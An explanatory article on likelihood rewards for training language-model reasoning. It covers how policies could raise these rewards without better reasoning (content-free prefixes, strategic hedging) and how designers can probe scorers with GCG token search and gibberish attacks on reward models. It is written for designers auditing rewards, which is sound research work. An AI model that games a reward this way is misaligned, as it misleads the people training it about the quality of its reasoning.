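# Exploits that reinforcement learning finds against likelihood rewards and that token search misses

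## Rewarding reasoning by the probability of a known answer

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a rule gives the output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward outputs more frequent. Developers of large language models use it to improve reasoning, the working that a model writes down before it answers, often called a chain of thought. The reward usually comes from checking the final answer, and is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Likelihood rewards don't require this check. They use questions whose answers are already in the dataset, and they are higher when the model's reasoning makes the known answer more probable.

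A model might also raise that probability without reasoning any better. One way to look for such weaknesses is to search for a meaningless string that raises the probability of any answer. A model in training could also use other methods, written in ordinary fluent prose, and which of them could increase the reward depends on the details of these rewards.

The policy is the model being trained. The reference answer is the answer given in the dataset, and the scorer is the model that assigns a probability to that answer. The policy is often its own scorer.

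### The training loop

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and randomly draws one according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. Training uses this variation by having the policy, which is the model being trained, write several attempts at the same prompt, called rollouts. A reward function scores each rollout, and the algorithm compares its score with the rest of the group.

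Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, give the comparison rule of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 model:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and Aᵢ is the rollout's advantage. The algorithm makes a rollout's tokens more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose one of four rollouts earns 1 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25, so the successful rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and the other three about −0.58 each. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The leave-one-out method, a close relative of GRPO, compares each rollout's reward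 with the average reward of the others and skips the division.

Only reward differences within a group therefore affect the advantage. A habit that every rollout shares to the same degree gets no advantage, however much it inflates the scores. If only some rollouts have the habit, it does get one, and dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in reward into a full-sized update. The algorithm has no access to why a rollout scored well. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the answer check accepts, including wrong answers.

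### Why researchers dropped the answer check

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the reference. When it errs, it usually rejects a correct answer written in an unexpected form. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers, which accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. On general-science questions, rule-based checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers. A second language model can check answers instead, but it takes up memory during training and makes mistakes of its own. Gupta and Joshi mention judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

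*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses these problems with VeriFree, a likelihood reward for fields such as chemistry, law and economics, where nobody can write a reliable checking rule. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is motivated instead by long answers, such as whole mathematical proofs. No simple automatic procedure can judge whether a new proof is correct, but datasets contain many proofs. A likelihood reward can use them because it needs only the text of the reference answer and a model that can assign probabilities to it.

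The drawback is that the reward favours one wording of the answer. If the reference answer is "8/5", reasoning that leads the scorer to assign high probability to "1.6" loses reward even though the result is correct. To test how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues trained on mathematics questions with a set of equivalent answers instead of a single reference, and found a slight improvement.

There is some direct evidence that the probability of a reference answer tracks the quality of a response. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) had people mark eight responses to each of 100 prompts, 50 from each of two datasets, as correct or incorrect. They measured how well different rewards ranked correct responses above incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On general-domain questions, the probability reward did better than both a rule-based checker (0.61) and a specially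 trained checking model (0.69). The responses came from another group's released model, so no policy had adapted its writing to the reward. The result therefore supports the reward as a measure of quality in such responses, but it is little evidence of how well the reward works once a policy has trained against it.

### Scoring an answer that nobody samples

Let q be the prompt, z the reasoning in one rollout, and y the reference answer, made up of tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. The scorer reads q and z and gives a probability to y₁. It then reads y₁ as well and gives a probability to y₂, and so on to the end:

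pₜ = P(yₜ | q, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This procedure, called teacher forcing, gives the scorer the true earlier tokens of the answer at every step, even if it would have generated different ones. Suppose the reference answer is "New York City" and, for simplicity, that each word is one token. After reasoning that favours Boston, the scorer may give "New" a probability of 0.01. But the next step supplies "New", which makes "York" likely, and "City" is likely after "New York". A wrong conclusion in the reasoning may therefore lower the probability of only one token, while the rest of the answer scores well.

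Neither the formula for pₜ nor any reward built from it includes an answer written by the policy. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that sampling one is unnecessary. These models are transformers, which can process existing text in a single pass but need one step per token to write a new answer. In VeriFree, the policy can stop where its answer would begin, and the training program attaches the reference answer there. Other methods let the policy finish and then swap the answers. *GeneralThinker* (2026) describes keeping everything before the box that holds the final answer, putting the reference answer in the box, and feeding the altered text back to the current policy for scoring.

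*Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that scoring the policy's own answer instead of the reference would measure the model's agreement with itself, so a confident mistake would score as well as a confident correct answer.

Where the reasoning joins the answer, the same characters can split into different tokens depending on what follows them. Zhou and colleagues therefore cut the reasoning just before the closing bracket of the tag that opens the answer, where the text always splits the same way. A variant that cut after the bracket was less stable in training.

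### The formulas

The methods differ mainly in how they turn the token probabilities p₁, …, pₙ into one number. An example from Yu and colleagues shows how much this choice matters. Reasoning A gives the three tokens of a reference answer the probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, while reasoning B gives them 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The table applies each reward to both, using natural logarithms. In its last row, m is the number of rollouts in the group and Pᵢ is the sequence probability after rollout i.

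| Reward | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability (VeriFree) | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Log-probability per token | (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n | −1.69 | −1.15 |
| Group reward (JEPO) | log[(P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₘ) / m] | −3.97 for the pair | −3.97 for the pair |

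**Sequence probability** is the chance that the scorer, after reading the reasoning, would write exactly the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues show that when only one string counts as correct, this probability equals the average reward that an answer check would give. If the policy would write the right answer 30% of the time after a given piece of reasoning, checking a sampled answer gives a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, while their method, VeriFree, always gives 0.3. The expected reward is the same, but removing the randomness of the sampled answer makes the updates less noisy. In their main experiments, the policy wrote eight rollouts for each of 16 questions per step, over roughly 3,000 to 4,000 steps. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against 65.9% for the same model trained with a checking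 model.

A product of probabilities shrinks quickly with length. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a sequence probability below one in a billion. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. One of the original reasons for likelihood rewards was to make use of long answers, which this version does not do.

**Mean token probability.** RLPR, the method of Yu and colleagues, averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. B scores five times as high as A under the product but only about 2% higher under the mean. Yu and colleagues consider the mean more stable because one unexpected synonym no longer ruins the score. When they used the sequence likelihood instead, the trained model's score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5. But averaging also lets reasoning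 A earn 0.537 out of 1 while leaving the first token, where the answer is decided, at 1%, because teacher forcing makes the other two tokens easy to predict.

RLPR also subtracts a baseline, which is the mean token probability of the reference answer when the scorer is given no reasoning, and clips the difference to the range from 0 to 1. A gain over such a baseline is called lift. The baseline is the same for every rollout of a prompt, so it mostly cancels when the algorithm compares rollouts. Its remaining effect comes from the clipping, which gives zero to every rollout that scores below the baseline, however far below.

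**Log-probability.** Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the reward for a long answer no longer shrinks to almost zero. For example, the 200-token answer above scores about −21. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the per-token average, which stops long answers in the dataset from outweighing short ones. The division doesn't change the ranking of rollouts for a single question, because they are all scored against the same reference answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards in training and favoured the log-probability.

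Log-probability is overly sensitive to very improbable tokens. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the mean token probability hardly changes, but the token's log-probability drops by 4.6. Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, found that a few such tokens often dominated his scores, so he set a floor of −2 on each token's log-probability, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.135. A drawback is that this floor would make A and B tie in the example above, because the first token falls below it under both.

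**The group reward of JEPO.** Tang and colleagues built JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization) for long answers. Its target is the logarithm of the probability that the policy produces the reference answer, where the probability is averaged over all the reasoning the policy might write. Averaging the log-probability rewards of single rollouts falls short of this target, because the average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). JEPO therefore averages the sequence probabilities across the group before taking the logarithm. Larger groups reduce the shortfall.

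The result is one number for the whole group. To score each rollout, the algorithm subtracts the same quantity computed without that rollout, which credits the rollout for what it adds to the group's average. In the example, the pair's reward is −3.97. Without A it would be −3.46, so A receives −0.51. Without B it would be −5.07, so B receives +1.10. On mathematics questions with short answers, JEPO reached about the same test performance without an answer check as training with one.

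### Who does the scoring

In VeriFree, RLPR and JEPO the policy scores itself. The training program feeds the reasoning and the reference answer back into the current policy and reads off the probabilities. This is cheap, since no second model is needed for the scoring, but it means that the measuring instrument changes as training proceeds. In VeriFree the change is deliberate. Its update has two parts:

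(1/m) × Σᵢ [Aᵢ ∇log P(zᵢ | q) + Rᵢ ∇log P(y | q, zᵢ)]

The symbol ∇ denotes the direction to move the model's parameters to increase the quantity after it. The first term makes good reasoning more frequent, where Aᵢ is the rollout's reward minus the average reward of the others. The second term trains the policy to give the reference answer after the reasoning it has written, weighted by the reward Rᵢ. RLPR has no separate answer term, but its update covers the whole response, including the answer the policy wrote, so its answer probabilities also change.

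Researchers disagree about how strongly to train the answer. In the single-rollout form of JEPO, the second part has a fixed weight of 1. Zhou and colleagues argue that this could teach the policy to give answers that don't match its reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the reference answer is 6, the update still pushes the policy towards writing 6. In VeriFree this push is weak, because 6 has a low probability after that reasoning. Zhou and colleagues offer the argument as a hypothesis and did not test it separately. The group form of JEPO is less exposed to the problem, because the gradient of the group reward divides the weight of 1 among the rollouts in proportion to their sequence probabilities. In the example with A and B, A gets one sixth and B gets five sixths. But if every rollout in the group is wrong, the full weight still goes to training the answer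 after wrong reasoning. Tang and colleagues also scale the second part, with a coefficient between 0 and 0.01 for short answers and around 1 for proofs.

When the policy scores its own reasoning, the average reward can rise because the reasoning has improved or because the policy has become more likely to give the reference answer after almost any reasoning. Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the policy's average probability for the reference answer and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro during training, but a correlation over one training run cannot distinguish between these two causes.

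The other arrangement uses a separate model with fixed parameters. Ranard does this in a benchmark built from physics and mathematics papers. One model reads part of a paper and writes a forecast of how an equation continues. A frozen scorer then assigns probabilities to the true continuation, with and without the forecast in front of it, and the forecast's score is the lift per token:

lift = (1/n) × [log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x)]

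where x is the context that the scorer sees, z the forecast and y the hidden continuation. Ranard used two scorers from unrelated companies, Qwen3-8B and Kimi K2.6, so that a quirk of one model would be easier to notice. He trained no policy on the score. His argument for a frozen scorer is that it makes the signal reproducible and keeps it apart from the dynamics of training. A rise in reward must then come from the text, since nothing else has changed. That text may still owe its success to a peculiarity of the scorer, and a frozen scorer keeps its peculiarities for as long as training lasts.

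There are intermediate cases, such as NOVER, which scores with a copy of the policy that lags behind it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists a method for fiction that scores a plan by whether it makes the next part of the story more predictable to a frozen story generator. The scorer's input also matters. In VeriFree, RLPR and JEPO, the scorer is given all of the reasoning, so the reward acts directly on how the policy reasons. Ranard's scorer is given only the finished forecast, so the reward would affect the private reasoning behind it only indirectly.

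### What counts as an exploit

Gupta and Joshi distinguish the reward that a designer intends from the reward that the training program actually emits. An exploit raises the emitted reward without the improvement in reasoning that the reward was meant to measure. With an answer check, an exploit shows up as a wrong answer that passes. A likelihood reward is graded, so an exploit shows up as extra reward that does not come from better reasoning.

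The definition depends on the designer's aim, which is a choice. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct answer that rests on faulty steps. The reward is deserved if the designer wants correct answers, but not if the designer wants valid reasoning. The same text can therefore be an exploit in one project and a legitimate success in another, which matters for several of the strategies in later sections. The policy doesn't have to intend an exploit. Training reinforces whatever scored above the group's average, so a habit can spread through a policy's writing even if the model has no internal representation of the reward.

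A habit can spread this way only if the policy sometimes produces it. Gupta and Joshi call an error in the reward exploitable only when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A string that the policy never writes has no effect on training, however large a reward it would earn.

### What the policy cannot see

The policy usually receives only the prompt when it writes its reasoning. The training program attaches the reference answer after the reasoning is complete, and the policy's next attempt at the same prompt again starts from only the prompt. The reasoning can therefore contain only what the policy infers from the prompt using the knowledge already in its parameters.

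A policy that cannot read the reference answer cannot use the simplest exploit, which is to copy the answer into its reasoning. Ranard used the true continuation as a reference point for his benchmark, and in small test cases an exact copy brought the floored score to about −0.01 per token, where the maximum is 0. Without access to the answer, the policy has to raise the answer's probability in some other way. It can work the answer out, commit to a guess, or write something that helps with many of the answers that the prompt leaves open.

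A few methods show the answer to the model that writes the reasoning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes one, P2S, which generates candidate model solutions from the question and answer and keeps the one that makes the reference answer most probable. Tang and colleagues discuss a more general form of their objective that samples the reasoning from a second distribution conditioned on the answer, but they avoid it because training another large model would be expensive. In such designs the model can copy the answer into its reasoning, and the limits on a policy that cannot see the answer do not apply.

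A subtler exception arises because training often repeats questions. If the update includes an answer term, each pass trains the policy to give the answers to those questions, so it may later recall an answer that is not in the prompt. For their mathematics experiments, Tang and colleagues used a model that had already had supervised training on the same prompts, and they give this as the reason its reward was higher on the training questions than on the test questions.

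## Searching token by token for a prefix that raises any answer's likelihood

A designer can attack a likelihood reward before training anything on it, by putting one fixed string where the reasoning would go and measuring whether the reference answers become more probable. If a string unrelated to any of the questions raises the likelihood of most answers, part of the reward doesn't depend on reasoning. An optimiser can search for such a string, so the designer doesn't have to guess one.

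### One string for many answers

Take N question-answer pairs from the dataset, with questions q₁, …, q_N and reference answers y₁, …, y_N, and let nᵢ be the number of tokens in answer yᵢ. The search looks for the string c that maximises the average log-likelihood per token:

J(c) = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) log P(yᵢ | qᵢ, c)

c takes the place of the policy's reasoning in the scorer's input. In *GeneralThinker*, for instance, c would replace everything the policy wrote before the boxed final answer.

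The designer then fixes c and recomputes J on pairs held out from the search. The designer should report the lift on these pairs, which is J(c) minus the same average with the reasoning left empty. Without held-out pairs, a string could score well just by containing pieces of the answers it was fitted to.

A string can make every answer more likely only by taking probability away from continuations that aren't answers, because the probabilities of everything the scorer might write next add up to 1. For example, the scorer might give 40% to some explanatory remark after an empty reasoning slot and divide the other 60% among numbers. A string that rules out the remark and leaves the numbers in the same proportions would multiply the probability of each number by 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which adds 0.51 to the log-probability of every answer, right or wrong. A string might also help the scorer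 distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it can't supply any of the working because it is the same for every question.

The search objective should match the reward that training will use. A string that raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million adds 6.9 to the log-probability, a large gain under a log-probability reward but almost none under a sequence-probability reward.

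The closest published objective comes from Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*. They took an ordinary prompt, had a model write 100 documents from it, and searched for another prompt p that maximised Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | p), where dᵢ is the i-th document. Like a universal prefix, p is one string fitted to many texts. But the original prompt is already a good solution, and the documents share a topic, so words about that topic help with all of them. A universal prefix has neither advantage. They also suggest, but leave to future work, an extension with the same structure as J(c), in which one optimised prompt, followed by a different topic each time, makes the matching email likely.

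### Greedy coordinate gradient

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, which is too many to try. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't apply either, because it works by small steps and tokens are discrete. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to make chat models answer harmful requests, uses the gradient only to choose which token substitutions to try. It could also be used to search for a prefix that raises any answer's likelihood.

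1. Choose a starting string. *Talking Nonsense* (2024), which used GCG to find gibberish prompts for given target texts, starts by default from 20 exclamation marks. The length stays fixed from here on.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which is −J(c), with respect to each token choice. Inside the model, a token is a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, 1 for the token in use and 0 for the rest. The gradient gives a number for each entry, which estimates how the loss would change if the search put more weight on that token. For 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, this yields 640,000 estimates from one backward pass per question-answer pair.
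3. At each position, keep only the few tokens with the most promising estimates. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes this shortlist as the top k replacements, where k is a number that the user picks.
4. Build candidate strings that each differ from the current one by a single shortlisted token, and compute their actual loss. The estimates hold only for tiny changes, and swapping a whole token is a large change, so a swap with an excellent estimate may turn out to be useless.
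5. Make the best candidate the new current string and go back to step 2.

The method is greedy because it takes the best swap available at each step, even if a worse one would have led to a better result later. Melamed and colleagues warn that it doesn't always reach a good solution and may need many rounds.

Searching for a universal prefix takes a lot of computation because step 4 scores every candidate on every pair. With 200 candidates and 100 pairs, one round takes 20,000 forward passes, and 300 rounds take six million. A designer can reduce the computation by using fewer pairs, but then the prefix is more likely to fit those pairs and fail on others.

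Another approach is to optimise the vectors that represent tokens in the model, rather than the tokens themselves. Gradient descent works on these vectors, and Melamed and colleagues found that such "soft prompts" came closer to the original prompt's behaviour with more documents. But the optimised vectors need not correspond to any token. Earlier work that they cite found that these vectors lie away from those of real tokens, so rounding each one to the nearest token may lose what the optimisation gained. A policy can only write tokens, so finding a soft prompt that raises the likelihood of the answers would not show that any text does.

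### Why the results are usually gibberish

J(c) has no term for readability, and hardly any of the 10⁹⁰ strings are readable. Single-token swaps make a readable result even less likely, because turning one sensible sentence into another usually means changing several words together. GCG changes one token and keeps the result if the loss is low, whether or not it is still grammatical.

One of the prompts that Melamed and colleagues tried to recover was "Name two ways to aerate soil." The search returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". They measured how far each prompt shifted the model's behaviour from its behaviour under the original, on a scale where 0 means identical. The garbled string scored 3.7, while GPT-4's fluent guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", scored 19.4. The strange tokens do affect the output, because replacing single tokens with a marker for an unknown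 token generally changed it more for optimised prompts than for natural ones.

A fluency penalty adds the missing term. In the version from *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022), written in the notation used here for a single pair, the loss becomes

−λ₁ log P(y | q, c) − λ₂ log P(c)

where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ add up to 1 and P(c) is the probability that a language model gives to the string itself. The second part is large when c is improbable text, so the search has to give up some of the answer's likelihood for a more natural string. In the experiments of Melamed and colleagues this cost was noticeable. Over 100 prompts, the search without the penalty ended closer to the original in 70% of cases. The penalised strings had fewer odd tokens but were often still broken, such as "fersдро outline between active listening and regular listening". Removing about 15,000 tokens that didn't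 occur in an English corpus got rid of the foreign characters without a significant effect on the match.

The prompts in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* tended to contain words from the task's domain, and may also have corrected the model's balance between possible outputs. A fluency penalty can therefore bring the search closer to text that a policy might write. But the search still produces one fixed string, while a policy can write something different for every question.

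### Gibberish that beats the real context

Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, tested how easily GCG can raise the likelihood of a given text. To make models harder to fool, they propose training them to also reconstruct their input from gradients. For comparison, they attacked an ordinary transformer with three hidden layers and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, trained on simple short stories. They split each test passage into a beginning and a continuation. Starting from random tokens, they used GCG to search for a replacement beginning that made the continuation more likely, stopping after ten rounds without improvement or at a fixed limit.

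In one passage a boy is crying and "hoped someone would", and the text continues "help him. Suddenly, he heard a voice". The continuation has a loss of 11.55 after the real beginning and 10.11 after a string of fragments that includes "cake" and "smart would". These losses are almost certainly sums over the continuation's tokens, since an average of 11.55 per token would be worse than the 7.6 from guessing evenly among all 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary. If so, the continuation was about four times as probable after the fragments as after its real context.

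Gabrielli and colleagues report that such attacks succeeded 95.9% of the time against this model, judging success by how many tokens its responses to the real and substitute inputs had in common. Among the successful attacks, the average loss fell from 13.28 to 10.97, which corresponds to a tenfold increase in probability. They also used a separate model, Llama-3.2-1B, to measure how natural the beginnings were. The real ones had a perplexity of 44, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 44 equally likely tokens at each step. The substitutes had a perplexity of over 17,000.

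The search found similar strings for SmolLM-360M, a larger model trained by others. The loss on the continuation "British Army was divided" fell from 11.21 after the real text to 7.19 after a string that contained "British", "reforms", "Military" and "Division". The string is not a sentence, but it contains the first word of the continuation and words related to the rest. The search could choose those words because it had access to the continuation, which the policy normally does not.

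These static tests show that a short search can often find nonsense that makes a text more likely than its real context does. But Gabrielli and colleagues fitted each string to one continuation and did not try it on others.

### What "content-free" means

The SmolLM example shows why it isn't enough to call a string content-free because it looks meaningless. It isn't enough for the string to be the same for every question either, because a fixed string can still give away which answers are common in the dataset. A stricter definition uses an ideal reader who knows the question and how the string was produced. The string c is content-free if reading it never changes the reader's opinion about the answer:

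R(a | q, c) = R(a | q) for every question q and every possible answer a

Here R is the probability that the ideal reader assigns to an answer, and a is the answer's meaning, so "8/5" and "1.6" count as one answer. A content-free string can therefore still change the probability that the scorer assigns to a particular wording, or to any answer appearing at all. If such a string raises the likelihood of many reference answers, the scorer is responding to something that gives the ideal reader no reason to change its probabilities.

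Random tokens pass this test. If a random draw happens to include "Paris", the reader knows it was chance and learns nothing about any capital city. A token search such as GCG selects tokens because they make certain reference answers more likely, so "Paris" in its output is a sign that Paris is one of those answers. Whether a string is content-free can therefore depend on how it was produced, even when the characters are the same.

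"The answer is" also passes, although it is fluent. A reader who has the question already knows that an answer is due, and the phrase gives no new reason to prefer one answer over another. It may still change the scorer's likelihoods a great deal, because it makes explanatory remarks less likely and answers more likely, as in the 40% example. It would count as a universal content-free prefix if it produced lift on held-out pairs. A designer should try plain phrases like this before running a search that takes a lot of compute.

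A list of common answers, such as "0, 1, 2, 10, yes, no", is usually not content-free. It mentions no question and never changes, but it tells the reader that the answer is probably one of six. For multiple-choice questions that already print options labelled A to D, however, the list "A, B, C, D" adds no information and is content-free.

A search on a narrow dataset could easily produce such a list, since nothing in J(c) excludes it. The designer can check for this by splitting the held-out pairs by whether their answers share tokens with c. If the lift appears only in pairs that share tokens, it probably comes from the answer fragments in c.

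### Searches against other kinds of scorer

A literature search found no published universal-prefix search against a likelihood reward. Ranard's benchmark of equation forecasts comes close, with a control that replaces the forecasts with text from the paper itself. He did not optimise that text, and he calls a stronger adversarial search a natural next step. He argues that a shortcut without information specific to the example should gain far less than the true continuation. On 731 equations, with his floor on each token's log-probability, the true continuation gave a lift of 0.569 per token over an empty slot, and forecasts from GPT-5.5 gave 0.298. Such figures would help to judge a universal prefix, since a lift of 0.2 would matter much more than one of 0.02.

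*FlipJev* (2026) searches for a universal suffix, a single suffix that changes a classifier's decision on many documents. It fits each suffix to ten documents, tries up to 5,000 candidates, and counts the search as successful if the mean score on the ten exceeds 0.5 and a further check confirms it. The search succeeded on the DBpedia-14 dataset, where the suffix changed 63% of decisions on held-out documents. It also succeeded on questions from Yahoo! Answers, but that suffix changed only 33% of held-out decisions. On news articles and on research abstracts, the search used all 5,000 candidates without reaching the threshold, though the best suffix still changed 10% of held-out decisions. A classifier chooses among a few labels, so a suffix that makes one label more or less likely can affect many documents. Reference answers to open questions differ far more, which probably makes a universal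 prefix harder to find.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) attacks reward models, which score the quality of a response. It trains an attacking language model by reinforcement learning on that score, remapping the tokens the attacker writes so that the reward model receives non-linguistic text. Against one highly ranked reward model, the better of two remappings earned an average of 43.78, compared with 17.48 for reference answers by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning found gibberish here only because the remapping took the attacker's output outside natural language. Reward models are also easier to attack than likelihood rewards in one respect, because they score the gibberish itself. A likelihood reward scores a fixed reference answer that follows the gibberish, so the gibberish has to make that particular answer more probable.

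A universal content-free prefix that exploits a likelihood reward therefore remains a prediction. The formula allows one, and the single-text attacks show that nonsense can change likelihoods, but neither shows that one string works for many answers.

### What a hit proves and what a miss proves

If a search finds even one content-free string with clear lift on held-out pairs, the designer knows that this scorer can give extra reward for text without any reasoning. The average lift can be misleading, though, because log-probability is so sensitive to very improbable tokens that a large gain on one answer could hide small losses on dozens of others. The designer can check for this by looking at the median lift and the share of answers that improved.

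Reinforcement learning may not find a prefix that token search finds, because a policy that writes ordinary English may never produce 20 exclamation marks followed by fragments of Hungarian. A fluent prefix such as "The answer is" is more worrying, because the policy may already write it in some rollouts.

If the search finds nothing, that result applies only to the starting string, length and budget used. The starting string can matter a lot. When Melamed and colleagues started GCG from GPT-4's guess instead of arbitrary tokens, it ended closer to the original prompt in 90% of cases. So a failed search from exclamation marks is weak evidence about what a search from a sensible phrase would find. Length also matters because GCG never adds or removes tokens. A search over 20 tokens leaves out every longer string, and a policy's reasoning can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

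The budget can even change which model looks safer. Gabrielli and colleagues compared differently trained models at several limits on the number of GCG rounds, and one model resisted the attack better than another at a low limit but worse at the highest. Another of their models cut the attack's success rate from 95.9% to 0.8%, and a second training run gave the same result. Few harmful strings may exist for this model, or its gradients may no longer guide the search towards them. The rare successful attacks lowered the loss by 3.01 on average, compared with 2.31 for the ordinary model. Gabrielli and colleagues say this case needs deeper investigation.

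If a search finds no universal prefix, the scorer may be safe or the search may be too weak. A designer can partly tell which by first running the same search on single question-answer pairs. GCG should find strings for most of them, as it did for the story continuations. If it doesn't, its failure to find a universal prefix is little evidence that the scorer is safe. If it does, a failure on many pairs at once is better evidence that no such prefix is easy to reach from that starting string.

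Even then, the result holds only for the scorer the designer tested. If the policy scores itself, the designer would have to repeat the search on later versions of the policy.

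## Hedging across candidate answers

A policy that can't work out an answer can still influence how the scorer divides its probability among the candidates. It can write as if one candidate were certain, or it can hedge by writing reasoning that leaves the probability spread over several. For example, it can leave a doubt about a sign unresolved, give two calculations with different results without choosing between them, or stop an argument before its conclusion. All of these are ordinary prose, so an untrained policy may already write them in some rollouts.

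Whether hedging raises the reward depends on the reward formula. Statisticians have studied the same problem in forecasting, where a formula called a scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. In a likelihood reward, the forecast is the scorer's probabilities given the reasoning, and the outcome is the reference answer.

### Four candidates under two rewards

In this example, a question has four possible answers, A to D, each one token long, so the sequence-probability and mean-token-probability rewards are equal. The policy's knowledge gives A a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. These probabilities are accurate, so A is the reference answer for 40% of the questions that look like this one to the policy. The table shows the average reward over many such questions for three ways of writing the reasoning.

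| Reasoning | Scorer's probabilities for A, B, C, D | Expected log-probability reward | Expected probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to A | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −2.78 | 0.39 |
| Splits evenly | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.25 |
| Matches the beliefs | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | −1.33 | 0.28 |

Commitment has an expected log-probability of 0.4 × log 0.97 + 0.6 × log 0.01 = −2.78 and an expected probability of 0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.39. It is therefore the worst of the three under the log-probability reward and the best under the probability reward. Its low log-probability reward comes almost entirely from the 60% of questions where the reference answer has a probability of 0.01, which gives a log-probability of −4.6.

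An even split is a crude hedge, but under the logarithm it scores only 0.05 less than matching the beliefs exactly. Committing to A would beat the even split only if A were right more than 70% of the time, compared with more than 25% under the probability reward.

The example assumes that the policy cannot tell these questions apart. If training repeats a question until the policy memorizes its answer, committing to that answer scores best under both rewards.

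### Why the logarithm rewards honest beliefs

Suppose the reasoning changes slightly, so that a small amount of probability δ moves from B to A. Let b be the policy's belief in an answer and r the probability that the scorer gives it. The expected rewards change by:

log-probability: δ × (b_A / r_A − b_B / r_B)

probability: δ × (b_A − b_B)

The first expression is positive when A has too little probability relative to the belief in it, and negative when it has too much. It is zero for every pair of answers only if the scorer's probabilities equal the beliefs. The second doesn't depend on the scorer's probabilities, so if A is more likely than B, moving probability to A keeps helping until A has all of it.

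A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's true beliefs. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) sums this up as "honesty is the best policy". The logarithm is proper, while *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) gives the plain probability as an example of an improper rule.

A designer can't easily avoid this choice. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the logarithm is the only proper rule, apart from shifted or rescaled versions of it, that depends solely on the probability of the actual outcome. Other proper rules, such as the squared-error Brier score, also use the probabilities of the wrong answers. A scorer can compute those for the four letters of a multiple-choice question but not for every possible proof.

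Small changes to the reward can remove the incentive to hedge. With Ranard's floor of −2 on each token's log-probability, a confident mistake lowers the reward by at most 2. The expected reward for committing to A rises to −1.21, which is higher than the expected reward for matching the beliefs.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also affects whether it reinforces hedging or commitment. If every rollout in a group either commits to A or matches the beliefs, the division removes the size of the difference between the two scores and keeps only which one is higher. Commitment scores higher only when A is the reference answer, which happens 40% of the time, so GRPO would reinforce hedging in this example even with a probability reward. If A were right 60% of the time, it would reinforce commitment even with a log-probability reward. The leave-one-out method skips the division, so the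 expected rewards in the table apply to it directly.

### Calibration or a way to avoid deciding

There is a good case that hedging isn't an exploit. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives a 40% chance happen 40% of the time, and a policy that matches its beliefs in the example is calibrated. Its reasoning accurately reflects what it knows. Reasoning that committed to one answer would lead the scorer to favor a wrong answer in six cases out of ten, and might mislead a human reader too. Hedging also earns less than working out the right answer, which earns −0.03 when the policy gives that answer a probability of 0.97.

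However, the policy gains 1.44 in reward by expressing its actual uncertainty instead of committing to one answer, without learning anything about the question. A policy that always commits would have to raise its accuracy from 40% to about 72% to gain as much. If the designer wanted better reasoning, most of that increase in reward is misleading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always predicts the average frequency of an event. Such a model is perfectly calibrated but lacks sharpness, the ability to separate likely cases from unlikely ones.

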